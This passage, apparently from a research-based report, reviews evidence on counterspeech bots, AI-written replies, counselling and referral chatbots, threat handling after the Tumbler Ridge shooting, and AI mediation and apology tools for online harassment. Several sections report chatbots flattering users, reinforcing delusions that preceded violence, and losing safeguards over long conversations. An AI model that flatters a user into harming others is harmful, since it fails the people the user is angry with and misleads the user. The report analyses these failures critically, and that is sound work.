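The bot also made mistakes. In a test where half the comments were insults, 88% of the comments the language model flagged were insults. Insults are much rarer on Reddit, so without further checks a larger share of its flags would be wrong. The researchers reduced the problem by having the bot reply only if the comment also aimed an insulting word at "you", but it probably still replied to some people who hadn't insulted anyone.

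Popularity is a poor way to judge such a bot. Other Reddit users gave the most upvotes to the humorous pictures, but these were associated with more insults from frequent insulters in the following week.

### Replies written by AI

Unlike the bots on Reddit, which used prewritten text, a large language model can respond to what a person said. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) tested whether this helps. In the summer of 2024, they searched X for hateful posts and randomly divided the people who wrote them into five groups.

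Two groups got a stock message written by people. One group's message appealed to empathy, and the other's warned that hateful posts could damage the poster's reputation. Two more groups got messages with the same aims, but Llama 3, a language model from Meta, wrote each one in response to the person's post. The last group got no reply. The researchers checked every message before posting it from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. They then tracked 2,664 people for two weeks.

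An asterisk marks a result that differed significantly from no reply after the researchers adjusted for users' earlier behaviour.

| | Deleted the post | Later hateful posts per person | Change in average toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 7.1% | 9.1 | +3.4% |
| Stock message, empathy | 3.9% | 9.2 | +3.0% |
| AI message, empathy | 3.7%* | 8.2 | +9.7% |
| Stock message, warning | 7.7% | 8.0* | +1.9% |
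| AI message, warning | 5.2% | 9.2 | +4.5% |

Only the stock warning had a significant benefit, reducing hateful posts by about one over two weeks. People who got the AI's appeal to empathy were less likely to delete their post than people who got no reply. In direct comparisons, the AI's warning led to 0.84 more hateful posts than the stock warning, and its appeal to empathy increased toxicity more than the stock appeal did.

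Bär and colleagues suggest that recipients felt deceived when they noticed that a machine had written the tailored messages, or that the artificial sympathy annoyed them. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't ask the recipients. If it is right, the replies might work if they hid their machine origin better, but that would be a poor reason to hide it.

The word "backfire" may be too strong. Comparing each of the four messages against no reply on three outcomes, and each AI message against its stock version on the same outcomes, takes 18 tests. If none of the messages had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 60% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁸). Four results were significant, which is more than would usually happen by chance, but none was significant by a wide margin. The safest conclusion is that tailoring the replies brought no visible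 benefit.

Llama 3 is also an old model by now, and newer ones may write better replies. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) tests replies tailored to the user's profile, the conversation and the community's norms. Some of this tailoring can make replies seem more persuasive, but the study measures how good people think the replies are. This doesn't contradict the experiment on X, because a reply that people rate highly can still irritate the person it is aimed at.

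### Celebrities who speak before the abuse

All these replies come after the harm, whereas *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to prevent hateful posts. The researchers identified 73,136 Nigerian users of X who had posted, shared or liked hate against ethnic groups at least twice. For 20 weeks, they used paid advertisements to show about half of these users a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities promoted tolerance.

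Hateful posts and reposts fell by 2.5% in the group assigned to see the video. But X delivered it to only 45.8% of that group. If the video had no effect on people who never received it, it reduced hateful posts and reposts by about 5.5% (2.5 / 0.458) among those who did. Roughly three-quarters of the reduction remained over the four months after the campaign.

This is the most convincing evidence that a message can change what people post for months, because the trial was large and the researchers had chosen the outcome in advance. However, total posting fell by 4.6%, more than hate did, although the difference could be chance. The campaign may have led people to use X less without making their posts any kinder, but even then their targets would see less abuse.

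The effect was clear only among people whose posts had initially contained relatively little hate. It was not statistically significant for the more hateful half. Hemphill and colleagues found the reverse with appreciation, where only frequent insulters seemed to improve.

Jahani and colleagues also looked at 400 accounts outside the trial whose posts the participants had often shared. When a larger share of an account's audience was due to see the video, fewer people reposted its hateful messages, even among those who weren't in the trial. The researchers estimate that this halved the hateful reposts on average. That estimate assumes that each extra percentage point of the audience has the same effect, so it is less certain than the main result. Still, it suggests that appealing to the audience could limit the reach of people who ignore appeals themselves.

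A campaign like this is no substitute for dealing with Colin. He isn't repeating a common prejudice that a celebrity could speak against, and a 5.5% reduction would spare Ruth about one insult in 18.

### Why the results conflict

Appeals to empathy increased deletions in the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues but seemed to reduce them in the one by Bär and colleagues, even when people had written the appeals. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Based on the published results, the effect was probably an increase of about 1 to 6 percentage points in the first experiment, and between a decrease of about 5 points and no change in the second.

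Twitter may have changed between the two studies. Gennaro and colleagues finished theirs before Elon Musk bought the site. Bär and colleagues, who ran their experiment almost two years after the purchase, suggest that the site had become more hostile and that people had less to fear from posting hate. A reply like "we don't talk like that here" is less persuasive when many people clearly do. This explanation would fit the earlier finding that hostile threads encourage people to post hostile comments, but nobody has randomly varied both a site's hostility and the replies in the same experiment.

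Munger's experiment suggests that the speaker probably matters too. Later experiments mostly used accounts with no obvious race or sex, which avoids provoking people but loses the advantage of speaking as a respected member of the harasser's own group. The Nigerian campaign used people the audience already admired. It also had many more chances to influence people, because X showed the video about 50 times for each person it reached, while the other experiments relied on a single reply.

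The kind of abuse also differs. Someone who tweets about immigrants may not have pictured an immigrant reading it, so a reminder can tell him something new. Colin addresses Ruth by name and has watched her post less and less, so he knows she reads his insults, and he may want to hurt her. Munger's experiment and the two Reddit bots did deal with abuse aimed at a particular person, but Munger studied a racist slur, and many of the Reddit insults probably came from arguments in which both sides were angry.

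Empathy did best in one experiment, a stock warning in another and appreciation in a third. Some of this disagreement is probably noise from testing several messages on several outcomes. A better study would choose one message and one main outcome in advance, then test the message on several thousand people, including those who never offend again.

In all the experiments, the replies came from strangers or from bots posing as strangers, whereas Colin is most likely to hear from somebody he knows. He could ignore a stranger without consequence. A rebuke from a member whose layouts he has admired for years might embarrass him more, though it might also start a feud that splits the forum. Bystander training in schools deals with people who know each other, but there is stronger evidence that pupils can learn to step in than that harassers then stop.

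## Can a chatbot counsel people who harass others?

Chatbots can get some harassers to talk candidly about their behaviour. But in a large experiment on Reddit, people who had talked to one behaved no better over the following month. The conversations were short and did not treat anyone's distress, so the experiment did not test whether relieving distress reduces harassment. A chatbot could also do harm by agreeing with a harasser's grievance or mishandling a threat.

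A private conversation has one obvious advantage over a public rebuke, which is that Colin has no audience to perform for.

### How the Reddit experiment worked

Foote and colleagues needed records of removed comments, which only a forum's moderators could give them. They approached the moderators of 58 Reddit forums, and seven forums took part, including ones for cute animals, embarrassing stories, social skills and India. The seven ranged from 464,000 to 37 million members.

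Between August 2023 and April 2024, the researchers invited 7,393 people. Each had posted a comment that moderators or their software removed and that Perspective also scored as toxic. A bot that identified itself as a bot sent the invitations, which linked to information about the study. The researchers did not pay participants.

The researchers assigned people to a chatbot or a control group only after they had agreed to discuss their behaviour. People who agree may already want to change, so comparing them with people who refused would make the chatbot look more effective than it was. Of the 893 participants, 553 got a chatbot and 340 got no conversation.

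Everyone in the control group had also had a comment removed, and people in the first wave were told in their invitations that the comment was toxic. The experiment therefore measured the added effect of a conversation after a removal, not the effect of a conversation alone.

The researchers tried five styles of chatbot in two waves:

| | What the chatbot did | People |
|---|---|---|
| First wave | Explained why the comment was inappropriate | 106 |
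| First wave | Told stories about the dangers of toxic comments | 98 |
| First wave | Pointed to the forum's rules and how most members behave | 101 |
| Second wave | Asked what makes online conversations productive | 135 |
| Second wave | Asked whether the person had ever behaved online in ways they weren't proud of | 113 |

In the first wave, every chatbot opened by quoting the removed comment and asking why the person had written it. Many people became defensive or found the chatbot condescending. For the second wave, the researchers instructed the chatbots to be casual and friendly, and to discuss the person's behaviour in general.

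### What people told the chatbots

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations that included hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations that included self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

The two waves attracted different people, which may explain some of the gentler approach's large apparent advantage. The first invitation mentioned the removed comment, while the second asked only about how people interact on Reddit. Anyone who wanted to argue about the removal had less reason to accept the second invitation.

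The percentages for hostility and reflection also leave out people who never answered the chatbot's opening question. Judging by the number of people in the later analyses, that was about a tenth of those who got a chatbot in the first wave and a quarter in the second. Per invitation, the new approach led to far fewer hostile conversations but hardly any more reflective ones. If everyone who accepted had got a chatbot, 1,000 invitations would have led to about 51 hostile conversations in the first wave and 8 in the second, and about 21 reflective conversations in the first wave and 23 in the second.

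Some people spoke very openly about their behavior. The user who had written about being lonely explained that after being rejected online, "it's so easy to respond with all that pent-up anger and sadness". Another said the habit came from an upbringing in which anyone who didn't push back lost. Others thought their targets had deserved it, or defended their right to say what they liked. A few justified their comment and then admitted, one message later, that they shouldn't have posted it.

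The chatbots stayed calm throughout. People who tried to provoke them, or to trick them into misbehaving, often got bored and gave up.

### Did they behave better afterwards?

Foote and colleagues compared each person's behaviour in the four weeks before the removal with the four weeks after it. They found no significant difference between people who got a chatbot and the control group on any measure, and none of the five styles stood out.

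This could mean the chatbots didn't work, or that the experiment was too small to detect a benefit. A 95% confidence interval helps distinguish these possibilities because it is roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data. In the table, the intervals are in brackets and a minus sign means an improvement.

| | Average toxicity, in standard deviations | Chance of another removal, in percentage points |
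|---|---|---|
| First wave | −0.09 (−0.32 to +0.15) | −2.4 (−13.2 to +8.4) |
| Second wave | +0.05 (−0.13 to +0.22) | +0.2 (−8.0 to +8.5) |
| Combined | 0.00 (−0.14 to +0.14) | −0.8 (−7.3 to +5.8) |

The paper gives results only for the separate waves. The bottom row is their average, weighted by 1/*s*², where *s* is each wave's standard error, a measure of how imprecise the estimate is.

Together, the two waves make a large benefit unlikely. An improvement of 0.2 standard deviations, like that from therapy alone in Liberia, would fall outside the combined range, although the scales aren't identical. But an improvement of 0.1, which Hangartner's team found for a single appeal to empathy, would fit the data.

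So would a fall of seven percentage points in the chance of another removal. Moderators removed another comment from roughly 60% to 70% of the control group, so this would mean about a tenth fewer repeat offenders. That might well be worthwhile for a forum, given how cheap the chatbot is.

The figures include everyone who got a chatbot, though about one in six of them apparently never answered it. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, its effect on the others, good or bad, could be about a fifth larger than the table shows.

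### Why the conversations may have failed

The simplest explanation is that the conversations were too short. The median conversation had three messages from each side and took 21 minutes, while the men in Liberia spent at least 72 hours in group therapy.

Many participants also already knew their comments were toxic, so they learned nothing new when a chatbot explained this. Those who promised to improve may have been trying to look good, or may have meant it and then lost their temper as usual. The chatbots often gave sensible advice, such as to ask questions and listen, but hearing the advice didn't give participants practice in following it.

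Foote and colleagues find another explanation compelling. The people who had good conversations may have rarely offended anyway, leaving little to improve. In support of this, people who had been more toxic before the experiment were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot.

The link between a person's average toxicity and a hostile conversation is real but much weaker than the paper's text suggests. According to the text, going from one standard deviation below average toxicity to one above raises the probability of a hostile conversation by 0.80. But in the paper's table of results, even going across the entire toxicity scale, from 0 to 1, raises it by only 0.32. Someone who averaged 0.3 would then be about six percentage points more likely to be hostile than someone who averaged 0.1. The high rate of repeat removals also suggests that most participants had plenty of room to improve, though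 some of those removals may have been for other offences.

Some people may also have improved while others got worse. The researchers checked for this and found that neither reflective nor hostile conversations predicted a change in behaviour. In the first wave, people who reflected were 13 percentage points more likely to have another comment removed than similar people who didn't, though this could be due to chance. A moderator who reads a thoughtful apology from Colin shouldn't assume that the insults will stop.

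Finally, the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4, which are several generations old. Newer models might be more persuasive, though the old ones could already hold a good conversation, and there is no sign in the data that a better model helped. In the first wave, people who talked to the original GPT-4 did worse than those who talked to GPT-3.5. Which model people got depended on when they joined, so other changes over those months could explain the difference.

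More contact with harassers seems more promising than a better model. Foote and colleagues suggest asking people for a commitment, sending follow-up messages, and offering those who talk in good faith a chance to have a ban reversed. That chance would persuade more harassers to take part, but it would also give them a reason to fake remorse, and Ruth would be harmed if a moderator believed them.

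### Could a therapy chatbot do better?

The Reddit experiment is weak evidence against the root-cause approach. Foote and colleagues did not measure how participants felt, and their chatbots did not try to treat loneliness or depression. Three messages probably didn't change anyone's wellbeing, and if they didn't, the experiment didn't test how wellbeing affects aggression.

Other chatbots do seem able to relieve distress. A 2025 trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, in 210 American adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks, while the others went on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by about 0.85 standard deviations more among those who used it.

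It is easy for a treatment to do better than a waiting list, because people on the list get no attention and know they are missing out. The participants also wanted help with their own symptoms, which many harassers don't want. The trial did not test whether anyone became less aggressive.

Suppose a chatbot improved harassers' wellbeing by as much as 0.85 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of improvement reduced aggression by 0.2, the invented figure used earlier. Aggression would fall by 0.85 × 0.2, or 0.17 standard deviations. By the 16/*d*² rule, researchers would need about 550 harassers in each group to detect this, and those given the chatbot would have to keep using it for weeks. Foote and colleagues gave a chatbot to about that many people in their whole experiment.

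A chatbot could instead coach Colin to calm down before he posts. That approach has better evidence, but it would still need a trial with people who harass others online.

### Referring people to human help

A chatbot can direct people to help instead of providing it. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation and the Internet Watch Foundation, two charities that work against child sexual abuse, developed the reThink chatbot, which appeared on the British version of Pornhub when people searched for sexual images of children. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, the site's owner maintains a list of more than 28,000 banned search terms. Anyone who used one saw a warning that this behaviour is illegal, and the chatbot pointed them to Stop It Now, a confidential service for people worried about their own behaviour.

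The Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink Chatbot evaluation* reports that the chatbot appeared 2.8 million times between March 2022 and August 2023 and led to 1,656 requests for information or services. That is about one request for every 1,700 appearances. Scanlan's *reThink Chatbot* adds that 490 users visited the Stop It Now website after seeing a warning, and that the service identified 68 callers who had used the chatbot.

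Searches for abuse images on the site also fell, and most sessions that triggered a warning did not include another such search. This is encouraging, but someone could stop searching in one session and start again the next day or on another site. The drop is also hard to attribute to the chatbot. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *reThink Chatbot Evaluation Report* says a warning message had been running for a year before the chatbot was added. WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos* reports about 4.4 million warnings, roughly half of them with the chatbot. To isolate the chatbot's effect, the site would have had to show it to a random half of the people who got the warning.

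Advertisements can do a similar job. Moonshot, a company that works to prevent violent extremism, has advertised mental-health support to Americans who searched for violent far-right material. It reported that these people were more likely to click on the ads than a comparison group was. A click shows some interest in help, but not that anyone got help or gave up extremism.

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a tougher version of the same idea in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes it as a way to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. When someone tries to find abuse material, ChatGPT explains the consequences and where to get support. OpenAI also deletes the conversation and suspends the person for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available during the suspension, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free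 CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI suspends repeat offenders for longer, and may close their accounts or report them to the authorities.

This could suit harassment too. The forum could suspend Colin for a week but leave him access to one page, where he could talk to a chatbot or find a counsellor.

### A chatbot that takes the harasser's side

A counsellor has to listen to Colin without agreeing that Ruth deserves what he does to her. Chatbots tend to flatter users, partly because developers train them on people's ratings, and people like hearing that they are right.

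In experiments released in 2025, the computer scientist Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot flattered them became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated their chatbot more highly than other participants rated one that didn't flatter them. User satisfaction would therefore be a bad way to judge a chatbot meant to rehabilitate people who harass others.

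The worst reported cases involve people who were losing touch with reality. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* describes a man who came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that his elderly mother was spying on him and trying to poison him. He killed her and then himself. The article also cites reports of ChatGPT reinforcing delusions that led to harassment, stalking and domestic violence. These news reports show that an agreeable chatbot can badly fail the person its user is angry with, but they can't show how common this is or whether the users would have become violent anyway.

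In the Reddit experiment, the chatbots generally avoided this. When one man blamed the stupidity of the person he had insulted, the chatbot acknowledged that he had reacted strongly but did not accept his account of the other person. It told him that name-calling was disrespectful and suggested better ways to make his point.

But disagreement can make people feel judged, and those who felt that a chatbot was judging them often left or became hostile. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" In the second wave, friendlier chatbots provoked less hostility but didn't improve anyone's behaviour, so a designer who makes the chatbot more agreeable to keep Colin talking may not help him behave better.

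Extending the counselling beyond three messages may make the problem worse. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over a long conversation, so the chatbot could become less reliable just as Colin begins to trust it.

A chatbot that has only Colin's account also can't check it. Foote and colleagues gave their chatbot the removed comment, and participants complained that it didn't understand the context. A forum could supply the whole thread, so that the chatbot could check it if Colin falsely claimed that Ruth started the argument.

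### When a user reveals a threat

Some harassers will tell a chatbot that they want to hurt someone. The chatbot's operator then has to choose between offering support, closing the account and telling the police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company makes this choice for ChatGPT. Software looks for signs of danger, and trained staff read the flagged conversations in context. They may dismiss the case, pass it on for deeper investigation or close the account. If OpenAI finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it tells the police. When people seem likely to harm themselves, ChatGPT directs them to crisis lines, professionals and people they trust.

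OpenAI published this in April 2026, after a case it had not reported to the police. In June 2025, its systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. OpenAI closed the account, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports. Staff considered contacting the police but decided against it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). OpenAI later said it had seen no imminent and credible risk.

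On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself, DW reports. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that she had evaded the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name.

OpenAI has since said that under its revised rules it would have alerted the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). The rules now take into account that a dangerous person might never mention a target, a weapon or a date.

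Victims' families and the province have sued OpenAI. They allege that its global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). In December, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*). Courts in California have recognised such a duty for therapists since the 1970s, but Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that it has never been applied to an AI company.

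OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures come from a defendant, and one case can't show how often such advice works. But if the figures are right, she ignored hundreds of recommendations, and a chatbot that can only repeat its advice doesn't adequately protect people in danger.

Telling the police more often would also have drawbacks. Seek Your Sounds reports OpenAI's view that a visit from the police can distress the account holder. Mistakes would also be common without careful review. Suppose 10 out of 100 million users are planning an attack, and software catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

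The rule *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*) can help here too. If preventing an attack does 99 times as much good as a needless police visit does harm, reviewers should call the police once they think the chance of an attack is above 1%. A flag alone would not justify a call, but a worrying conversation read by a trained person easily might. Requiring imminent danger sets a much higher threshold, which someone planning an attack eight months ahead may never meet.

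OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether this is many or few. It would be even more useful to know how many of the referrals turned out to be justified.

According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation if someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may suspend the account if this happens several times. This makes sense for a general chatbot, which might feed the fixation by continuing. A rehabilitative chatbot that did the same would abandon Colin when he most needed a counsellor, and perhaps nobody else would learn of the danger. It would be safer to hand the conversation to a person.

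For Ruth, the important question is who finds out. OpenAI's list of people it may contact includes the police, a teenage user's parents and, soon, a contact an adult user has chosen in advance, but not the person under threat. If Colin told the forum's chatbot that he knew where Ruth lived and meant to go there, a moderator would need to see the message within minutes, call the police and warn her. A forum shouldn't run such a chatbot unless it has someone who can do this at any hour, and it should tell Colin that this could happen before he starts talking.

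## Can AI mediate the conflict or help repair the harm?

AI can make a disagreement more pleasant when both people are willing to talk, at least during a single conversation. There is no good evidence yet that AI mediation stops one-sided harassment, and mediation is poorly suited to that problem. An apology can help some targets, but most people want the abuse to stop first, and a bot that arranges apologies has been tested only in a tiny trial.

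### Why mediation suits quarrels better

Suppose two other members of the model-railway forum, Priya and Tom, disagree about whether a new locomotive is accurate. After ten posts they are calling each other liars. Both have a complaint, and each can offer to stop insulting the other. A mediator can help each understand what the other meant and return them to discussing the locomotive.

Ruth has nothing to offer Colin in return for better behaviour, because she isn't doing anything to him. A mediator looking for a compromise would have to ask her to give something up, such as posting less often, and Colin would then gain from insulting her. Even a neutral request for everyone to calm down would be unfair, since it implies she shares the blame.

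These cases can be hard to tell apart by reading a single thread. The last few posts might look like a quarrel even if Colin has insulted Ruth 60 times in the past three weeks and she has insulted him once. Before an AI system offers to mediate, it should look at earlier threads and count the hostile messages each person has sent. Even an equal count can mislead if one person has power over the other, for example because he knows where she lives.

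### How a language model mediates

Li and colleagues tested language models on real quarrels from Reddit. They started with 1,834 posts from forums on subjects such as games, religion and sport. A language model rated how likely each post's comments were to contain a flame war, then picked out the two people who had fought most. The researchers kept every branch of the discussion in which both appeared, including other people's replies, which gave them 737 threads.

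The mediating model first judges a thread and then writes a message to steer it. For example, it might identify the point where Priya and Tom's argument turned nasty as when Tom called her photograph a fake. Its message might then acknowledge both sides' concerns and ask Tom which detail in the photograph looks wrong.

To grade the mediations, Li and colleagues had three language models propose principles for mediating each thread well. Human annotators corrected the combined list, and another language model used it to score each mediation out of 10. The grading model gave all 12 tested models similarly high average scores, between 7.8 and 8.4.

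The researchers then used a small language model to simulate the participants. They report that its replies contained less toxic language and fewer exclamation marks after mediation, but about as much arguing as before.

Real people might ignore the mediator or turn on it together. Even in the simulation, the size of the improvement is unclear, because the published table compares mediating models with one another and gives no figures for threads without a mediator. The table also leaves out the commercial models, which scored highest.

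The models wrote longer, harder-to-read messages than human mediators did, asked fewer questions and used the word "you" less. That impersonal style might suit Priya and Tom, but a mediator that avoids "you" may also avoid telling Colin that he is the one who has to stop.

### Tests with real people

A model can also help people before they post. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 people in October 2022 and paired each with someone who disagreed with them about American gun laws. In some randomly chosen pairs, one person got help from GPT-3, an early language model. When that person tried to send a message, the software sometimes offered three alternatives. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged that they were entitled to their view, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send or edit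 any of these, or keep the original.

People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. When a writer received at least one suggestion, their partner rated the conversation about 4 percentage points better than people in unassisted pairs did, and was about 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents in general. The writers did not rate the conversation better. Neither side changed its views on guns more than the control group did. The researchers welcomed this because they wanted to improve the conversation without pushing people towards a position.

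The benefits didn't last. When the researchers contacted people again nearly three months later, they found no remaining effect.

The participants disagreed about policy but had agreed to talk, and the study measured whether they felt heard and respected, not whether they stopped abusing anyone. Colin could reject the suggestions, as most people did with Twitter's prompts. If he accepted them, Ruth would benefit from receiving fewer insults, but she couldn't tell whether he had changed or the software had just reworded his messages.

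Another kind of tool warns people that a conversation is getting tense. *Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) describes ConvoWizard, a browser extension built for ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum. When someone starts a reply, a model estimates from the conversation so far the chance that the next comment will be uncivil. If the estimate is above 0.55, the extension shows a red warning. It then rescores the draft every five seconds and shows whether the reply is likely to raise or lower the tension.

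In a two-month experiment, the extension hid its warnings in a random half of the discussions each user joined. When people saw a warning, they spent 9% longer on their reply, and their edits tended to reduce the estimated risk, whereas edits made without a warning tended to increase it. The effects were small, and only 14 people completed this part of the study. The same model produced the warnings and the risk estimates, so some users may just have learned which wording lowers its estimates.

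Chang and colleagues designed the tool for people who mean well and get carried away. They refused access to accounts without an established history on the forum, partly because a troll might try to write comments that trigger the warning. Colin could use the deepening red to see which insult would work best. Showing the forecast only to moderators would be safer. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) describes this use, in which alerts let moderators step in before a discussion gets out of control.

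The experiment in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) comes closer to live mediation. People played the seller in a dispute with a buyer over a purchase. Some had no mediator, some had a language model that could interrupt, and some had a human mediator, who was another online worker rather than a trained professional. The instructions listed personal attacks as one reason to step in. The title states the researchers' conclusion, and "create value" in bargaining means finding a deal that leaves both sides better off.

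Mediation had a good chance of working in this setting because participants lost a bonus if they walked away from the dispute. But Colin gains nothing by reaching an agreement with Ruth unless the moderators make his access to the forum depend on it.

An AI mediator may be useful even when people know it is an AI. In two randomised trials from 2024, a bot joined ten-minute group discussions about AI in healthcare and raised arguments that nobody had mentioned. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that this worked even when the bot's name identified it as an AI. But the trials dealt with the variety of arguments, and people may react differently to a bot that comments on their temper.

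### What it means to repair the harm

In restorative justice, a trained facilitator usually meets the target alone first to help her work out what she wants. If she and the harasser both agree, they then meet, sometimes with friends or other members of the community. They discuss what happened, whom it affected and what would repair the harm, such as an apology, money or a promise about future behaviour.

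Trials of restorative justice in schools have found at best a small effect on bullying. Results from other settings often look better, but *Sensemaking, Support, Safety, Retribution, Transformation* (Xiao, Cheshire and Salehi, 2022) cites a warning that restorative justice is voluntary, so the people who choose it may benefit more than others would.

Restorative justice is also harder to use online. People there are often anonymous and have weak ties to one another, so a harasser may not care what the community thinks, as Xiao (2024) points out in *Empowering Online Harm Survivors to Addressing Harm with a Restorative Justice Approach*, a dissertation that includes interviews with players and moderators of the video game Overwatch. The process also takes a lot of work, which usually falls to volunteers.

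### How ApoloBot arranges an apology

Doan and Seering (2025), in *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools*, tried to reduce that work with ApoloBot, a program for Discord, where people chat in communities called servers. If Ruth and Colin's forum were a Discord server, it would work like this:

1. A moderator mutes Colin for a week, using a command that also names Ruth as the target and gives the reason.
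2. The bot opens a private thread with Ruth and asks whether she would like an apology. If so, she writes a request.
3. The bot opens a separate thread with Colin and tells him that an appropriate apology could end the mute early.
4. If Colin writes one, a moderator reads it and decides whether to pass it on.
5. Ruth accepts the apology or rejects it.
6. If she accepts, the moderator can unmute Colin.

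If anyone declines or runs out of time, Colin serves the full week. Ruth never has to talk to him directly. The bot follows a fixed script and doesn't use a language model, so the study tests whether online apologies are practical, not how well AI can handle them.

Doan and Seering interviewed 16 moderators, six of whom then installed the bot for four weeks. Only two used it, and the other four had no suitable case.

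One of the two said that people usually stayed unfriendly after an ordinary mute but went back to normal after an apology. That is encouraging, but the moderators chose which cases to try, and they probably chose people who seemed likely to reconcile. Doan and Seering did not interview any targets or harassers. With so few cases, the study can't show how often harassers apologise, whether they behave better afterwards or whether the targets feel safer.

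The interviews are more informative about where moderators would want such a tool. They thought it would suit jokes that caused unintended offence and criticism that had turned into insults, but not doxxing or fraud. They also thought it would work best between people who know each other slightly. Close friends usually settle things in private, and strangers may not care enough to apologise. Colin and Ruth may know each other well enough, but three weeks of insults is very different from a joke that went wrong.

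Some moderators of competitive gaming servers expected their members to mock the idea. On another server, many members turned against the bot after a rumour spread that it was recording everything people wrote. Some still resisted it after the moderators corrected the rumour.

### What targets want

Surveys suggest that people would rather have the harasser removed than meet him. Schoenebeck, Haimson and Nakamura (2020), in *Drawing from Justice Theories to Support Targets of Online Harassment*, asked 573 American adults to imagine that somebody was hostile to them on social media, then to rate ten possible responses. These are the average ratings for how desirable five of them were, with higher numbers meaning more desirable:

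| Response | Rating |
|---|---|
| Banning the person | 5.5 |
| Removing the content | 5.2 |
| Paying the target and her supporters | 4.7 |
| Requiring a public apology | 4.6 |
| An online meeting with the person and a mediator | 3.5 |

Women were more likely than men to say that the meeting would not restore justice to them. Asian participants liked it more than white participants did, and people who had supported a target of harassment liked it more than those who hadn't. A website would therefore disappoint some users whether it offered mediation to everyone or to nobody.

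The preference for removal and bans extends beyond the United States. In *Women's Perspectives on Harm and Justice after Online Harassment*, Im, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,993 people in 14 regions, including Mongolia, Cameroon and Pakistan. They asked about four kinds of harassment, from insults to the sharing of sexual photos. For all four, requiring an apology was less popular than removing the content, labelling it as a violation or banning the harasser. Women favoured both bans and apologies slightly more than men did, by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

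People in both surveys were imagining the harassment. Xiao and colleagues interviewed 28 university students about harassment they had actually suffered, mostly as teenagers. The students listed what they had wanted from their friends, the website, their school and the harasser, then arranged these wishes on a timeline.

Many people who had been harassed first wanted to make sense of what had happened. One hoped to learn why the harasser did it, to be sure it was his fault and not hers. Nearly all wanted emotional support, and about half put it first. They also wanted to be safe, and those who wanted the abuse to stop immediately usually relied on moderators. Some wanted an apology from the harasser or a conversation with them, but generally after they had support. Others doubted that talking to the harasser would achieve anything.

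Fewer than half included punishment, and they usually put it near the end. Bans were popular in the surveys, but a ban can also keep people safe. Someone who wants Colin banned may not care whether he suffers, as long as he can't reach her. The interviews may also have made punishment seem less important, because the researchers based their questions on restorative justice.

If Ruth is like these students, the first useful conversation would be with her. Xiao built SnuggleSense, a website that helps targets think through what happened and plan what to do, using suggestions from people with similar experiences. Xiao reports that targets found this more helpful than working without guidance. A language model could offer similar help, and could also collect Colin's posts so that Ruth doesn't have to reread them all when she reports him.

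### Does an apology have to be sincere?

Critics object that an apology made under pressure is worthless. ApoloBot makes this problem worse by rewarding apologies, since Colin can post again if he says he is sorry.

In an invented example, moderators mute 100 harassers, of whom 40 are sorry and 60 aren't. If apologising doesn't shorten the mute, 30 of the sorry ones and 6 of the others apologise, so about 83% of the 36 apologies are sincere. If apologising can end the mute early, all 40 of the sorry ones and 45 of the others apologise, so only about 47% of the 85 apologies are sincere. The incentive produces ten more sincere apologies, but it gives targets less reason to believe any apology they receive.

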